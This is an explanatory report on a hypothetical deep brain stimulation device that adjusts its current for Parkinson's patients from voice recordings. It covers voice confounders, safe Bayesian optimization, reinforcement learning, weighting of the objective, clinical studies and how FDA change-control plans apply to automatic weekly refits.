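### One change, two opposite remedies

Tripoliti and colleagues found that speech problems often appear at stimulation strengths lower than those that best control limb movement. A clinician can see this conflict and settle it with the patient, but software that measures only the voice cannot detect it.

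Suppose the example device is delivering 2.5 mA, and the patient's speech is less clear this week than last week. The disease may be undertreated, in which case more current could help, or the current may be spreading into the fibers that control the face and tongue, in which case the patient needs less. If Q(u), the quality of speech at strength u, rises to a peak and then falls, the same value of Q can occur on either side of the peak. A single recording can measure Q but not its slope, which determines whether the controller should raise or lower the current.

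If the model has learned to raise the current when speech is unclear, but the current is the cause, each increase would make the speech worse and prompt another. At 0.1 mA a day, the device would reach its 3.0 mA limit in five days and stay there. A model that has learned to lower the current when speech is unclear could take an undertreated patient down to 2.0 mA in the same time, leaving the limbs stiff and slow.

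Loudness is not a safer guide. In one study that Tripoliti and colleagues review, 78% of 32 patients became harder to understand even though their voices had grown louder. Variation in loudness is ambiguous too. Sousa and colleagues found that it increased when patients moved better, but also when they had dyskinesia, because involuntary movements of the chest and vocal folds make the volume jump. A patient with dyskinesia may need less stimulation.

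The way a patient's speech changes can hint at where the current is spreading. Spread sideways from the subthalamic nucleus tends to produce a strained voice, while spread toward the back and midline tends to disturb rhythm and coordination. But stimulation can also cause quiet, flat speech that sounds like Parkinson's, and many patients have a mixture. Stimulation on the left more often harms articulation, and the reviewers suggest reducing that side first, although a recording does not show which lead is responsible.

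Clinicians can check whether stimulation is impairing a patient's speech by switching the stimulator off for about a minute. If the patient quickly becomes easier to understand, stimulation was at least part of the problem. They can also test one side at a time. Software could run the same tests, but it would have to withdraw treatment briefly and would miss speech changes that take days or weeks to emerge. It is safer to give the controller a measure of movement as well as voice.

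### What else changes a voice

Many things besides stimulation alter a recording. Some vary from call to call and partly average out, while others last long enough to affect a whole weekly refit.

Medication timing is probably the most serious confounder, because levodopa changes the same voice features the controller would use. A patient who normally phones her daughter after lunch might start calling at 7 a.m., before her first dose. Her recordings would sound worse, and the software might raise the stimulation for the whole day, including the hours when levodopa is working and extra current could cause dyskinesia.

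A cold makes the voice hoarse, which raises jitter and shimmer, and it can easily last through two refits, so the software could mistake it for a worsening of the disease. Suppa and colleagues excluded smokers and people with respiratory disorders, so their 87% accuracy applies to voices unaffected by these conditions.

Fatigue and low mood can both make speech slower, quieter and flatter, much as undertreated Parkinson's does. Thies and colleagues list sleep, time of day and how the person feels among the influences that are hard to control. A bereavement or a month of poor sleep could therefore cause the controller to increase the current. Mood is especially hard to account for because apathy and anxiety can also change after DBS, so the controller's design could not treat them as unrelated to stimulation.

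Background noise can have the opposite effect, making a patient's speech seem better than it is. People raise their voices in a noisy room, and the software could classify the extra volume as improvement and reduce the current. Noise can also fill the gaps between words, so that pauses seem to disappear.

Of the voice measurements, loudness depends most on the microphone. In open space, doubling the microphone's distance from the mouth lowers the sound level by about 6 decibels, so a patient's voice may seem to weaken suddenly when they switch to speakerphone. A new phone could shift the measurements permanently. According to Sousa and colleagues, such differences affect pitch less than loudness.

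Language probably has a smaller effect. The Bern patients were tested in German, French, Italian or English, and the features did not differ significantly between languages, though only one patient spoke English. But a bilingual patient who spends a week speaking a second language with relatives may pause more and use a different melody, and the software could classify that as a decline.

Other people's voices can contaminate the data. If the software mistakes a healthy husband's voice for the patient's, she will seem to have improved and may lose stimulation she needs. Other speakers must also consent to being recorded, which is a matter for the device's release.

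Asking the patient to do the same short test every day would remove some of these problems. The protocol used in Bern takes five to ten minutes. But home tests produce many unusable recordings. *Evaluation of smartphone‐based testing to generate exploratory outcome measures* (2018) had to discard 15% of the held-vowel data, compared with 3% of the data from the other active phone tests.

### Voice, brain signals and motion sensors

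Voice is the slowest of the three signals. Medtronic's controller can respond to a local field potential in under a second. Researchers at UC San Francisco have built a stimulator that detects brain signals linked to each step and adjusts within fractions of a second, as Krigel (2026) reports in *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson’s Patients’ Every Step*. Phone calls are much less frequent, and *Large language model analysis of real-world phone calls* (2026) collected 34,000 of them over two years, about 19 per participant a month. At that rate, the example device would refit its model on four or five calls a week, and two bad ones could distort the result. Voice might suit slow adjustments over days, but it could not track a single levodopa dose as it takes effect and wears off.

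None of the signals is very specific. According to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2026), a review, the brain rhythm that most adaptive systems use explains only 17% to 20% of the differences in motor severity between patients. The 37% from the Bern speech study is higher, but it describes improvement after a large dose. Neither figure measures how well a signal follows one patient from hour to hour. The brain rhythm also drifts with medication, so clinicians have to review the thresholds periodically.

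A different brain signal may be more specific. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2025) describes a blinded study of four patients in which machine learning identified a 65 Hz rhythm, half the stimulation frequency, as a highly robust marker of the "on" state. Using this rhythm to adjust stimulation roughly halved the time patients spent with their most bothersome symptom. The sample was small, but the study tested closed-loop stimulation, which the speech studies have not done.

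Motion sensors can fill in some of what speech misses. Speech reveals almost nothing about tremor, and researchers have used motion sensors mostly to predict tremor and dyskinesia. The sensors are less well proven for slowness of movement, and the watch readings in ADAPT-PD did not agree with the standard measures. Sensor accuracy can also decline over time. Souei, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, cite a system using muscle and motion sensors that detected every tremor episode at first, and 50% to 100% of episodes in sessions a week or more later.

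Almost every patient has a phone that can record their voice, whereas the ADAPT-PD researchers found a usable brain rhythm on both sides of the brain in only 65.2% of patients. But the implanted lead can record day and night, while a phone can record speech only when the patient talks. People who live alone or already have poor speech may therefore provide the least data.

Voice is also the only one of the three that directly measures speech impairment, a common and disabling side effect of the treatment. It gives only indirect evidence of how well the patient walks or uses their hands.

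### What exists so far

Searches of the medical literature and trial registries turn up no trial that adjusts DBS based on a patient's voice, although an unregistered or very recent one could exist. The published work consists of proposals and of studies that correlate voice with symptoms or treatment.

Several studies of adaptive stimulation measure speech only as an outcome. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease demonstrates reduced speech side effects*, Little, Tripoliti and colleagues let abnormal brain signals trigger the stimulation and found less speech impairment in short-term tests, with no loss of benefit for other movements. A pilot trial listed by the registry site Syfrah tests whether adaptive stimulation is better than continuous stimulation for speech, walking and falls. TrialX's *Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation in Speech Study* describes a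 plan to document speech in 80 patients before, during and after surgery, alongside 40 patients without implants.

*Deep Neural Network Approaches for Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation*, a study listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, has a title that sounds closer to the example device. Researchers at Mass General Brigham planned to record brain activity while patients listened and spoke, to find better brain signals for controlling stimulation. The site lists the study as withdrawn, with no participants.

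Souei and colleagues reviewed 239 studies of artificial intelligence in DBS and found none whose system had reached routine clinical use. Of the 73 studies on adaptive stimulation, two tested their model on patients from another institution and six tested it on data from a later time. Only 2.5% of all 239 studies considered how to manage a model over its working life.

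## How a learned controller would choose the settings

Nobody has built the example device, but researchers have tried out most of the parts it would need, some in patients and some only in simulation. Put together, those parts could give a device with this specification, again with illustrative numbers:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Pulses | 130 Hz and 60 microseconds, fixed |
| Contacts | The clinician's choice, fixed |
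| Strength | 2.0 to 3.0 mA in steps of 0.1 mA, which gives 11 settings |
| Speed limit | At most 0.1 mA a day |
| Input | The patient's side of ordinary phone calls, plus a short finger-tapping test on the phone each day |
| Score | 0 to 100, higher is better; voice and movement count equally |
| Safety check | Predicted score minus two standard deviations must reach 68 |
| Learning | Automatic refit once a week |
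| Fallback | 2.5 mA, reached within minutes and exempt from the speed limit |

The tapping test is there because speech alone gives too little information about the limbs.

The software contains two models. A scoring model turns the recordings into a score between 0 and 100. A response model predicts this patient's score at each of the 11 settings. The weekly refit changes only the response model. If the scoring model changed as well, a score of 73 in June might correspond to a different condition from a score of 73 in May, and the software could no longer compare settings tried in May with those tried in June.

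### One week of tuning

Suppose the patient has spent the past few weeks at 2.5 mA. One cycle would run like this:

1. Over the week, the phone records the patient's side of five calls and seven tapping tests.
2. Software discards the noisiest recordings and measures features such as pitch variation, pauses and articulation rate in the rest.
3. The scoring model compares these features with the patient's own earlier recordings. It gives voice 74 and movement 72, so the combined score is 73.
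4. A search algorithm picks the setting most worth trying next, which in this case is 2.8 mA.
5. The software checks the proposal against the limits. The clinician-set range allows 2.8 mA, but the setting fails the safety check, so the software takes the best candidate that passes, 2.6 mA.
6. The next morning the implant goes from 2.5 to 2.6 mA, the most it may change in a day, and stays there for the week.
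7. At the end of the week, the scoring model rates the new recordings. The software adds the result to its history, refits the response model and starts again.

The last step credits the whole week's score to 2.6 mA, although the slower symptoms will still partly reflect 2.5 mA. The designers could hold each setting for four weeks instead of one, but trying all 11 would then take most of a year.

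Grado, Johnson and Netoff (2018), in *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation*, simulated a controller with two loops. The fast inner loop times the pulses to the brain's rhythm, and the slow outer loop adjusts the inner loop's parameters based on the results. The example device has only the slow loop, so its current stays the same all day.

### Bayesian optimization with a safety check

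Steps 4 and 5 could use Bayesian optimization, a method for finding a good setting in few tries when each try takes a lot of time or effort. The software predicts a score for every setting, including untried ones, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings produce similar scores. A result at 2.5 mA therefore changes the prediction for 2.6 mA more than the prediction for 3.0 mA.

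Suppose the software tries setting a and measures the score y. For any setting b, the new prediction is

m′(b) = m(b) + [k(a,b) / (v(a) + s²)] × (y − m(a))

and the new variance, the square of the standard deviation, is

v′(b) = v(b) − k(a,b)² / (v(a) + s²)

Here m and v are the old predictions and variances, s² is the variance of the noise in one week's score, and k(a,b) is the covariance between the scores at the two settings. This covariance shrinks as the settings get further apart.

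Suppose the model initially predicts a score of 70 at every setting, with a standard deviation of 5. Each weekly score also has noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation between the predictions at 2.5 and 2.8 mA is 0.8. The patient scores 75 in the first week at 2.5 mA. The prediction there rises to 72.5, halfway to the measurement, and its standard deviation falls to 3.5. At 2.8 mA, which is untested, the prediction rises to 72 and its standard deviation falls to 4.1. With this much noise, the patient would have to spend six weeks at 2.5 mA to bring the standard deviation there below 2.

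To choose the next setting, the software needs a rule that weighs a high prediction against a chance to learn something. A common one is expected improvement:

EI(x) = (m(x) − f)Φ(z) + σ(x)φ(z), where z = (m(x) − f) / σ(x)

In this formula, f is the best score so far, σ(x) is the standard deviation at setting x, and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution and density. A setting can rate highly because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

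Some months in, the best score so far is 73, at 2.5 mA, and the model predicts the following for two other settings:

| | 2.6 mA | 2.8 mA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 73 | 74 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 4 |
| Expected improvement | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Prediction minus two standard deviations | 69 | 66 |
| Safety check (at least 68) | Passes | Fails |

Expected improvement alone would select 2.8 mA, mostly because the model's prediction at that setting is so uncertain. The safety check blocks 2.8 mA because of the same uncertainty. If the model is right, the chance that the patient's true average is below 68 is about 0.6% at 2.6 mA and about 6.7% at 2.8 mA. Results from 2.6 and 2.7 mA would reduce the uncertainty at 2.8 mA. If the standard deviation there fell to 3 and the prediction stayed the same, 2.8 mA would just pass the check.

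At first, no setting would pass, because 70 minus two standard deviations of 5 is 60. The method therefore needs a starting setting that someone has already found safe. For the example device, this is the fallback of 2.5 mA, which the clinician has tried in person.

*Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* applies the same approach to robots, where a bad setting can wreck the machine. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) used a version of it in people with severe spinal cord injuries to search for spinal stimulation settings that would help them grip. Bad settings in that treatment are often painful.

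The fullest account in DBS is *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (2022), in which Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues tested 15 patients. Nine had Parkinson's and six had essential tremor, a disorder whose main symptom is shaking. The software set the implant directly, waited ten seconds, and scored tremor from a smartwatch while the patient did two ten-second tasks. Patients also rated their side effects. In the software's scoring, a mild side effect canceled one point of tremor improvement on a four-point scale, and a moderate one canceled all of it.

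In the first phase, with ten patients, a clinician set the highest strength the software could try. In the second phase, with seven patients, two of whom had also been in the first, the software had to find the limit itself. It started at 1 volt (the study's older implants measure strength in volts) and used a separate Gaussian process to predict side effects at each contact. The researchers didn't fully trust this model, so they also capped the size of each increase. With the simplest contact arrangement, the strength could go up by up to 1 volt after no side effects, by up to half a volt after mild ones, and not at all after anything worse.

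The search needed an average of 15.1 settings in the first phase and 17.7 in the second. In an earlier study with different patients, a search through a fixed grid needed 25.2. Tremor control was statistically comparable to what each patient's own clinician had achieved. Across the two phases, five patients preferred the automated setting, four preferred their usual one and eight had no preference, although patients and examiners knew which setting was on during the final comparison.

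Those searches took a single visit because tremor responds in seconds. At one setting a week, the example device would need about four months for the same number of tries. The disease, the medication and the patient's life might all change in that time.

*Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, a 2025 simulation study, found that standard methods perform poorly when stimulation has only a small effect on the outcome, as it does in most neurological and psychiatric uses. The model's predictions are most uncertain at the edges of the permitted range, so the algorithm keeps testing settings there. Methods that corrected for this did substantially better. For the example device, the edges are 2.0 mA, where undertreatment is most likely, and 3.0 mA, where side effects are most likely.

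*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues, 2025) used such a correction in rats. In every animal, the algorithm found the stimulation strength that gave the fastest reactions in a decision task. But reaction times are noisy, and the algorithm had 775 trials per rat. A patient who makes 19 calls a month would need more than three years to supply that many recordings. The rats' reactions also changed as soon as the stimulation did, so each trial fairly tested the current setting.

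### Reinforcement learning and the cost of exploring

Reinforcement learning is the main alternative. Its software learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, and tries to maximize the rewards that follow. For the example device, the state could be the current strength and recent scores, the action could be to raise, hold or lower the strength by 0.1 mA, and the reward could be the week's score. The quantity to maximize is the return:

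G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is this week's reward, r₁ is next week's, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a point of benefit six weeks from now counts for 0.53 of a point today. A policy can therefore accept a poor week for the sake of a good month, which suits a treatment whose benefits arrive slowly. The version of Bayesian optimization above can't do that, since it judges each setting by its own week.

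The drawback of reinforcement learning is that it needs a lot of experience. The software has to try actions that look bad to find out whether they are. This is harmless in a simulator. Under the example device's speed limit, testing 3.0 mA for one week would take five days to go up from 2.5 mA, seven days of recordings and five days to come back, a total of 17 days for one data point. If 3.0 mA slurs the patient's speech, she has to live with that while the software learns it. No one can return her to her earlier state to try a different strength, as a programmer could in a simulation.

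Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, avoided most of this by training on past data. Their controller read brain signals from a research implant and adjusted the stimulation strength in real time. They tested it on four patients during monthly clinic visits. At each visit they collected data, including some from controllers that varied the strength at random within a set range. Between visits, they trained new policies on everything recorded so far. They then estimated each policy's return using a second model, of how the patient's brain responds to stimulation, and tested only the most promising policies at the next visit.

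The learned controllers controlled symptoms as well as fixed stimulation did while using significantly less energy. The advance estimates also ranked the policies accurately, which may be more useful to anyone who must judge an update before a patient receives it. Testing learned policies in patients is unusual. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists this study as having a clinical trial, while the work it lists on ventilation, sepsis and sedation was evaluated only on old records.

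The example device could use the method, but it would have less data to learn from. Gao and colleagues had a brain signal reading at every time step. They got the patient's rating, the test of slowness and the tremor score only once per session, and they had to design their evaluation model specially to handle such sparse results. The example device would have only such once-per-session results. Bayesian optimization seems the better fit for that reason and because its safety check is easier to state and inspect.

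### The score decides the outcome

Either method will pursue whatever score the designers give it. Suppose a patient's true scores at three strengths are these:

| Strength | Voice | Movement | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mA | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 2.5 mA | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| 3.0 mA | 65 | 78 | 71.5 |

A controller that scores only voice selects 2.0 mA, and one with equal weights selects 2.5 mA. If w is the weight on voice, the controller selects 3.0 mA when w is below 0.4, 2.5 mA when w is between 0.4 and 0.67, and 2.0 mA when w is above 0.67. Data about the patient cannot determine what w should be, because that depends on which symptoms the patient would rather tolerate. For example, a teacher might accept stiffer hands to be understood in class, while a carpenter might not.

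Suppose the device uses voice alone and, over five days, lowers the current from 2.5 mA to 2.0 mA. Its voice score rises from 74 to 80, but the patient's movement score drops from 72 to 60. The safety check doesn't help, because it uses the same voice score. It would pass 2.0 mA as long as the standard deviation was no more than 6, and it would reject 3.0 mA, the best setting for movement, however certain the model was. A more accurate model would make this worse by reaching the wrong setting sooner and with more confidence.

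Similarly, two patients in the tremor study, 04 and 07, had worse tremor on the automated setting than on their usual one. Sarikhani and colleagues think this was probably because these patients shook most when writing and drawing spirals, tasks the software had never tested. Cooper and Netoff (2022), in *Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm*, suggest that human programming has the same problem. Walking often responds poorly to DBS, and they suspect this is because clinicians usually choose the settings for other symptoms.

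Adding more measures helps, but an average can hide a decline in one of them. Fekri Azgomi, Louie and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and optimizing deep brain stimulation to enhance gait in Parkinson's disease*, tuned stimulation for walking in three patients. Their index gave equal weight to walking speed, arm swing, and the steadiness of step length and step timing, and it improved by 18%, 2% and 8% in the three patients. In the first and third patients, however, step length became 19% and 22% more variable, which is often associated with instability and falls. The index still rose because the other measures improved enough to compensate. Patients' own rankings of the settings generally agreed with the index. The researchers also reported each measure separately, so the increase in variability was visible. A weekly refit that stored only the index would not have recorded it.

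Missing data can also raise a score. If a patient stops phoning friends on her bad days, the remaining recordings come from her good days. A setting that gives her more bad days could then look like an improvement.

Chance has a similar effect. If all 11 settings are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate will on average be about 3 points too high. A controller that always moves to the setting with the highest estimate will therefore tend to get worse results than estimated, and it may keep changing the current for no benefit.

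Designers can limit the damage by giving each outcome its own minimum. If movement must also stay above 68, the example device can't choose 2.0 mA, whatever the voice score. Designers can also show the clinician the trade-off instead of a single best setting. *Multi-objective data-driven optimization for improving deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2021) treats symptom relief and side effects as two separate objectives and searches for the settings where neither can improve without worsening the other. Someone then has to pick one of those settings, and a device that refits itself overnight would have to do so without a clinician's input.

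### What researchers have tested in the clinic

Most human studies of learned tuning concern programming aids, software that proposes or tries settings during a visit, with staff in the room. The patient then goes home on a fixed setting. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) used Bayesian optimization to reduce rigidity. *Multiple input algorithm-guided Deep Brain stimulation-programming for Parkinson’s disease patients* (Gülke, Juárez Paz and colleagues, 2022) combined sensor readings with the clinician's own ratings of several symptoms, so the software didn't depend on one signal.

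The best results that Souei and colleagues cite come from dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions. Programming guided by machine learning reduced symptoms by 74.9%, compared with 63.3% for expert programming. Safe Bayesian optimization cut adverse events from 12% to 5%. Programming software has also had more external testing than adaptive stimulation, with 4 of 27 studies testing their model on patients from another institution.

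Staff in these studies do more than operate the equipment. In the tremor study, they repeated a task when a patient did it wrong. Two patients' tremor varied greatly during the session regardless of the stimulation, since anxiety and talking make tremor worse. A clinician can see that a patient is anxious and discount the reading, but a watch only measures the shaking. The software could be stopped by hand, and it received patients' reports of side effects after every setting.

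The walking study relied heavily on human judgment even though its learned model worked well. The neurologists fixed the contacts and set safe ranges for strength, frequency and pulse width. The model made its first predictions after about 11 settings, and the team tested its best and worst predictions at later visits, which were 64 days apart on average. Neither the patients nor the physical therapist who ranked their walking knew which setting was on.

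In all three patients, the setting that gave the best walking index had a different frequency from the usual one, 60 Hz in two patients and 180 Hz in the third. The example device can't change its frequency, so its search could never find such a setting. This limit makes the device simpler and safer, but the 11 settings it can reach may all be worse for a given patient than one a clinician would have found.

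### Learned settings at home

Far fewer studies follow a learned setting out of the clinic. In the walking study, one patient took an optimized setting home after the neurologist had reviewed it. The patient could switch to it for long walks and back to the usual setting for other symptoms, and used it for an average of 4 hours and 37 minutes a day over 64 days. Fekri Azgomi and colleagues count this as evidence that the method works in daily life. The ability to switch was also a safeguard, because a patient who felt worse would know which change to undo and could undo it at once.

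*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2024) is the blinded study of four men in which machine learning identified the 65 Hz rhythm. Each patient received adaptive stimulation and the best standard setting clinicians could find, in random order. Motor symptoms and quality of life were both better with adaptive stimulation. NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* says that such a system must become easier to program and adjust, and that researchers need to test it in larger and more diverse groups.

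*Movement-responsive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a single-patient study by Dixon, Strandquist and colleagues, may be the closest anyone has come to how the example device works. They wanted the implant to raise the stimulation strength whenever the patient moved. The patient recorded the training data alone in a home office for about 25 minutes a day over six days, doing standard hand movements and typing while two watches measured arm movement. Bayesian optimization then tuned a decoder that recognizes movement from brain signals. The software compared hundreds of signal combinations for each side of the brain, and the researchers loaded the best one onto the implant.

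The dataset that Dixon and colleagues released in 2025 covers 12 further days of testing the decoder at home. The decoder set the stimulation to 1.6 mA at rest and 2.2 mA during movement. For comparison, the patient also had constant stimulation at 1.9 mA and an inverted version that lowered the current during movement. With the decoder, the patient typed faster and had less dyskinesia than on constant stimulation. The dominant hand also moved faster than with the inverted version, which suggests that the timing of the current mattered as well as the amount. Souei and colleagues report that the benefit lasted 14 months.

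In this study, the software learned offline from data that a patient had collected at home over a week, with no researcher present. The patient did structured exercises while a watch checked whether the arms were moving. The example device would go further than any of these human studies. It would learn from whatever calls the patient made, with a tapping test as its only check, and would put each new model into use without anyone reviewing it.

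Work on controllers that keep learning during treatment is at an earlier stage. Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, object that most recent reinforcement learning needs offline training and too much computing power for an implant. Their method needs less computing power, learns during use, adjusts both frequency and strength, and is simple enough for a clinician to follow and correct. They tested it in a computer model of the brain circuits involved in Parkinson's. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) also used a simulated brain. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) used a brain-on-chip model and restricted its algorithm to signals that doctors could measure in a living patient. All three measure success by how much stimulation suppresses a brain rhythm.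 Their models produce no speech, so these studies can't test whether a controller could learn from a voice.

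## Deciding which changes need approval, and by which route

Something in the example device changes almost every day. The stimulation current varies, the software refits the patient's model once a week, and the manufacturer will occasionally want to improve the software for all patients. Only some of these changes alter the device the FDA approved, and the manufacturer must identify those changes before choosing a route for them.

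### Four kinds of change

In the formula u = f(x, θ), the stimulation strength u depends on the recent signal x and the settings θ. A device that learns also needs a procedure for revising θ:

θ′ = g(θ, D)

Here D is the week's recordings, g is the refitting procedure and θ′ is the result. In the example device, θ is the patient's response model. The scoring model, which turns recordings into a score out of 100, is part of g. Changes fall into four kinds, depending on which part of the formulas they alter.

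| Change | What moves | Example | Needs FDA approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Only u | The current drops back to 2.5 mA after a fault | No |
| Patient refit | θ, in one patient | The software adds this week's score at 2.6 mA and updates its predictions | Disputed |
| Shared retraining | g, in every patient | The manufacturer retrains the scoring model on new recordings | Yes, and a PCCP can cover it |
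| Redesign | What the device measures, aims at or treats | The manufacturer adds a watch, or extends the device to another disease | Yes, and a PCCP can cover only some of it |

Medtronic's adaptive stimulator adjusts its current throughout the day according to thresholds a clinician set, and the FDA approved it to do that. Reprogramming it at a clinic visit is also normal operation, because the approved labeling provides for it.

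### Shared retraining and redesign

Shared retraining is the best fit for a PCCP. The manufacturer's engineers would collect recordings, retrain the scoring model, test it and send one new version to every patient. The FDA guidance lists such retraining among the suitable modifications, provided the new data come from the intended patients and from "the same type and range of input signal."

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Its De Novo authorization included a PCCP. The updated version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets on test patients who were not in the training data. The protocol also called for comparing it with the previous version in each patient subgroup, to confirm that it performed no worse for any of them.

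Unlike a diagnostic tool, the example device has a response model for each patient that is based on scores from the current scoring model. Updating the scoring model for all patients would make every response model less reliable at once.

Redesign is more mixed. A new phone is the easy case because the guidance treats a different make or model of recorder as a new source of the same signal. A motion-sensing watch would be a new type of input, for which the guidance allows only "limited modifications," such as adding the patient's age. A watch that did the same job as the daily tapping test might qualify, but one that added walking to the score would be harder to defend as limited.

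Changing the objective is harder still. Suppose the manufacturer raised voice's share of the score from 50% to 70%. The best setting for the patient in the earlier example would drop from 2.5 to 2.0 mA, which would make the patient's movement worse, though the model would be as accurate as before. This change fits none of the three types of modification in the guidance, so it would probably need a supplement. But if the original approval let the clinician choose the weight for each patient within a set range, that choice would be ordinary programming.

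A plan almost certainly can't cover using the device to treat a new disease. Changes under a PCCP must stay within the device's intended use and, in general, its indications, because the FDA believes it could rarely judge a new indication in advance. The exceptions are narrow, such as naming one more compatible component. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, had taken the same position at a conference, as reported in *FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2024).

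A company that already sells a fixed-rule adaptive stimulator might hope to add learning through a change control plan. At the FDA's January 2025 webinar, someone asked about a similar case, adding AI to approved software that had none. FDA staff didn't rule it out, but Nicholas Petrick, one of the panelists, called the approach "a little bit problematic." The studies behind the original software may be very different from those an AI version needs. The first learned controller would therefore probably need its own clinical evidence and review.

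### Whether a weekly refit changes the device

Patient refits are the disputed case, and there is a respectable argument that they are normal operation. Suppose g never changes. After n weeks, the patient's model depends only on the starting model θ₀ and the recordings made since, D₁ to Dₙ. The strength is then

u = F(x, θ₀, D₁, …, Dₙ)

and F is the same function in week 100 as in week 1. On this view the approved learning procedure is the device, and a refit is the device operating with a long memory.

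Bayesian optimization fits the argument that self-tuning is not a modification. Refitting the response model adds a row to a table of settings and scores and repeats the same calculation, without changing the program code. Medtronic's dual-threshold mode already has a short memory, since its current at any moment depends partly on earlier signals, and nobody calls that a modification.

If this view is right, refits need neither supplements nor a PCCP, and the original PMA has to contain all the evidence. A trial would have to last long enough for patients' models to move well away from their starting points, and include the colds, new phones and altered pill schedules that patients will have at home. No trial can cover every sequence of settings over ten years, although a clinician can try all 11 settings in person. The PCCP framework would not require a test before each refit took effect,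 although the FDA could make one a condition of approval. Any change to g would still count as a modification.

The FDA's guidance expressly covers models that software modifies automatically, and Petrick confirmed at the webinar that this means continuously learning devices. The guidance also describes update frequencies ranging from once a year or less, for a device that is primarily "locked", to continuous, for one that adapts to new data. Outside the agency, the journal article *Predetermined Change Control Plans* presents the plans as a way to gain the benefits of continuous learning. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, recommends them for surgical software that learns, including high-risk products.

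By bringing continuous learning under PCCPs, the FDA implies that at least some automatic updates would otherwise need a submission.

Under this view, the manufacturer would have to make sure that each refit matched the Description of Modifications and passed the tests in the Modification Protocol. With 1,000 patients refitted weekly, that means 52,000 refits a year. If a refit failed the tests and the failure could not be resolved, the manufacturer would have to record the failure and not implement the refit. Suppose the protocol requires at least three usable calls a week, and a bug lets the software refit 40 patients' models on one call each. Those are 40 departures from the plan, and under the guidance, departures generally make a device "adulterated" and "misbranded," legal terms that expose a company to seizure of its products or an injunction. In return, every new model would be checked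 before it controlled a patient's stimulation, which the other view does not guarantee.

However, the FDA's guidance doesn't state that every automatic update would otherwise need a submission, and it doesn't define where operation ends and modification begins. A refit that raises the current from 2.5 to 2.6 mA could affect safety or effectiveness, which is the test for a PMA supplement. But a clinician can make the same change at a visit, which also affects the treatment, without anyone filing a supplement.

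A manufacturer that is unsure whether refits need a submission has to ask the FDA. It can't just list them in a plan as a precaution, because the guidance does not address plans for changes that need no submission. The FDA's Q-Submission Program lets companies get written feedback or a meeting before they apply, and the agency particularly encourages early contact about implants, automatic changes and local changes, all of which the example device involves. The guidance doesn't settle whether weekly refits belong in a plan, but the agency would probably put them in one, because the guidance plainly includes continuous learning.

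The dispute rests on the assumption that each change is a separate event that a manufacturer decides on. The flowchart FDA staff presented at the webinar begins with a manufacturer considering a particular modification. The manufacturer then compares it with the plan, carries it out and documents it.

The example device meets half of that assumption, because each weekly refit has a date, a version before and a version after, so software can log it as an event. A controller that learned from every call as it came in would have no such separate events to log. But nobody at the company decides on the example device's individual refits. The manufacturer made one decision, at approval, and the patient's phone calls determine the changes after that. Only software could compare 52,000 refits a year with the plan, so the FDA would have to approve the checking software too.

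*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) finds the same assumption in the FDA's quality rules for manufacturers. After a product's release, those rules require verification when its design changes, but a generative AI product may change continuously, or perform worse over time without any distinct modification.

### The argument over locked models

A locked model gives the same output for the same input until someone replaces it. Boris Babic and colleagues argued in Science in 2019 that locking a model gives up the benefits of learning and still doesn't guarantee safety, because the patients and conditions around the model keep changing. They wanted regulators to focus less on approving planned changes in advance and more on continuously monitoring risk.

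The argument is strong for Parkinson's. A response model frozen in January reflects the patient's disease and medication that month. Two years later, the patient's best setting might have moved from 2.5 to 2.8 mA, but the frozen model would still recommend 2.5.

One reply is that a locked model need not stay locked forever. A clinician can reprogram the device every few months, as happens now, and the patient keeps a treatment that a trial has tested. Faults are also easier to find when everyone has the same model, because a problem in one patient may affect the others too. Models refitted separately for each patient could all fail in different ways.

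Monitoring also needs an independent measure of how the patient is doing. The example device's score comes from the same recordings that guide the controller, so a flaw in the score would cause errors in both control and monitoring. Because section 515C requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, monitoring can supplement but not replace the original evidence.

The FDA returned to the subject on August 18, 2026, with a discussion paper on generative AI (models that produce new content such as text or images). *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the consultancy Innolitics, quotes the agency as considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for more monitoring after release. This monitoring might include repeating the original tests at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples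 of real outputs, and watching for drift. The discussion paper mentions a PCCP as one way to handle retests of a modified device.

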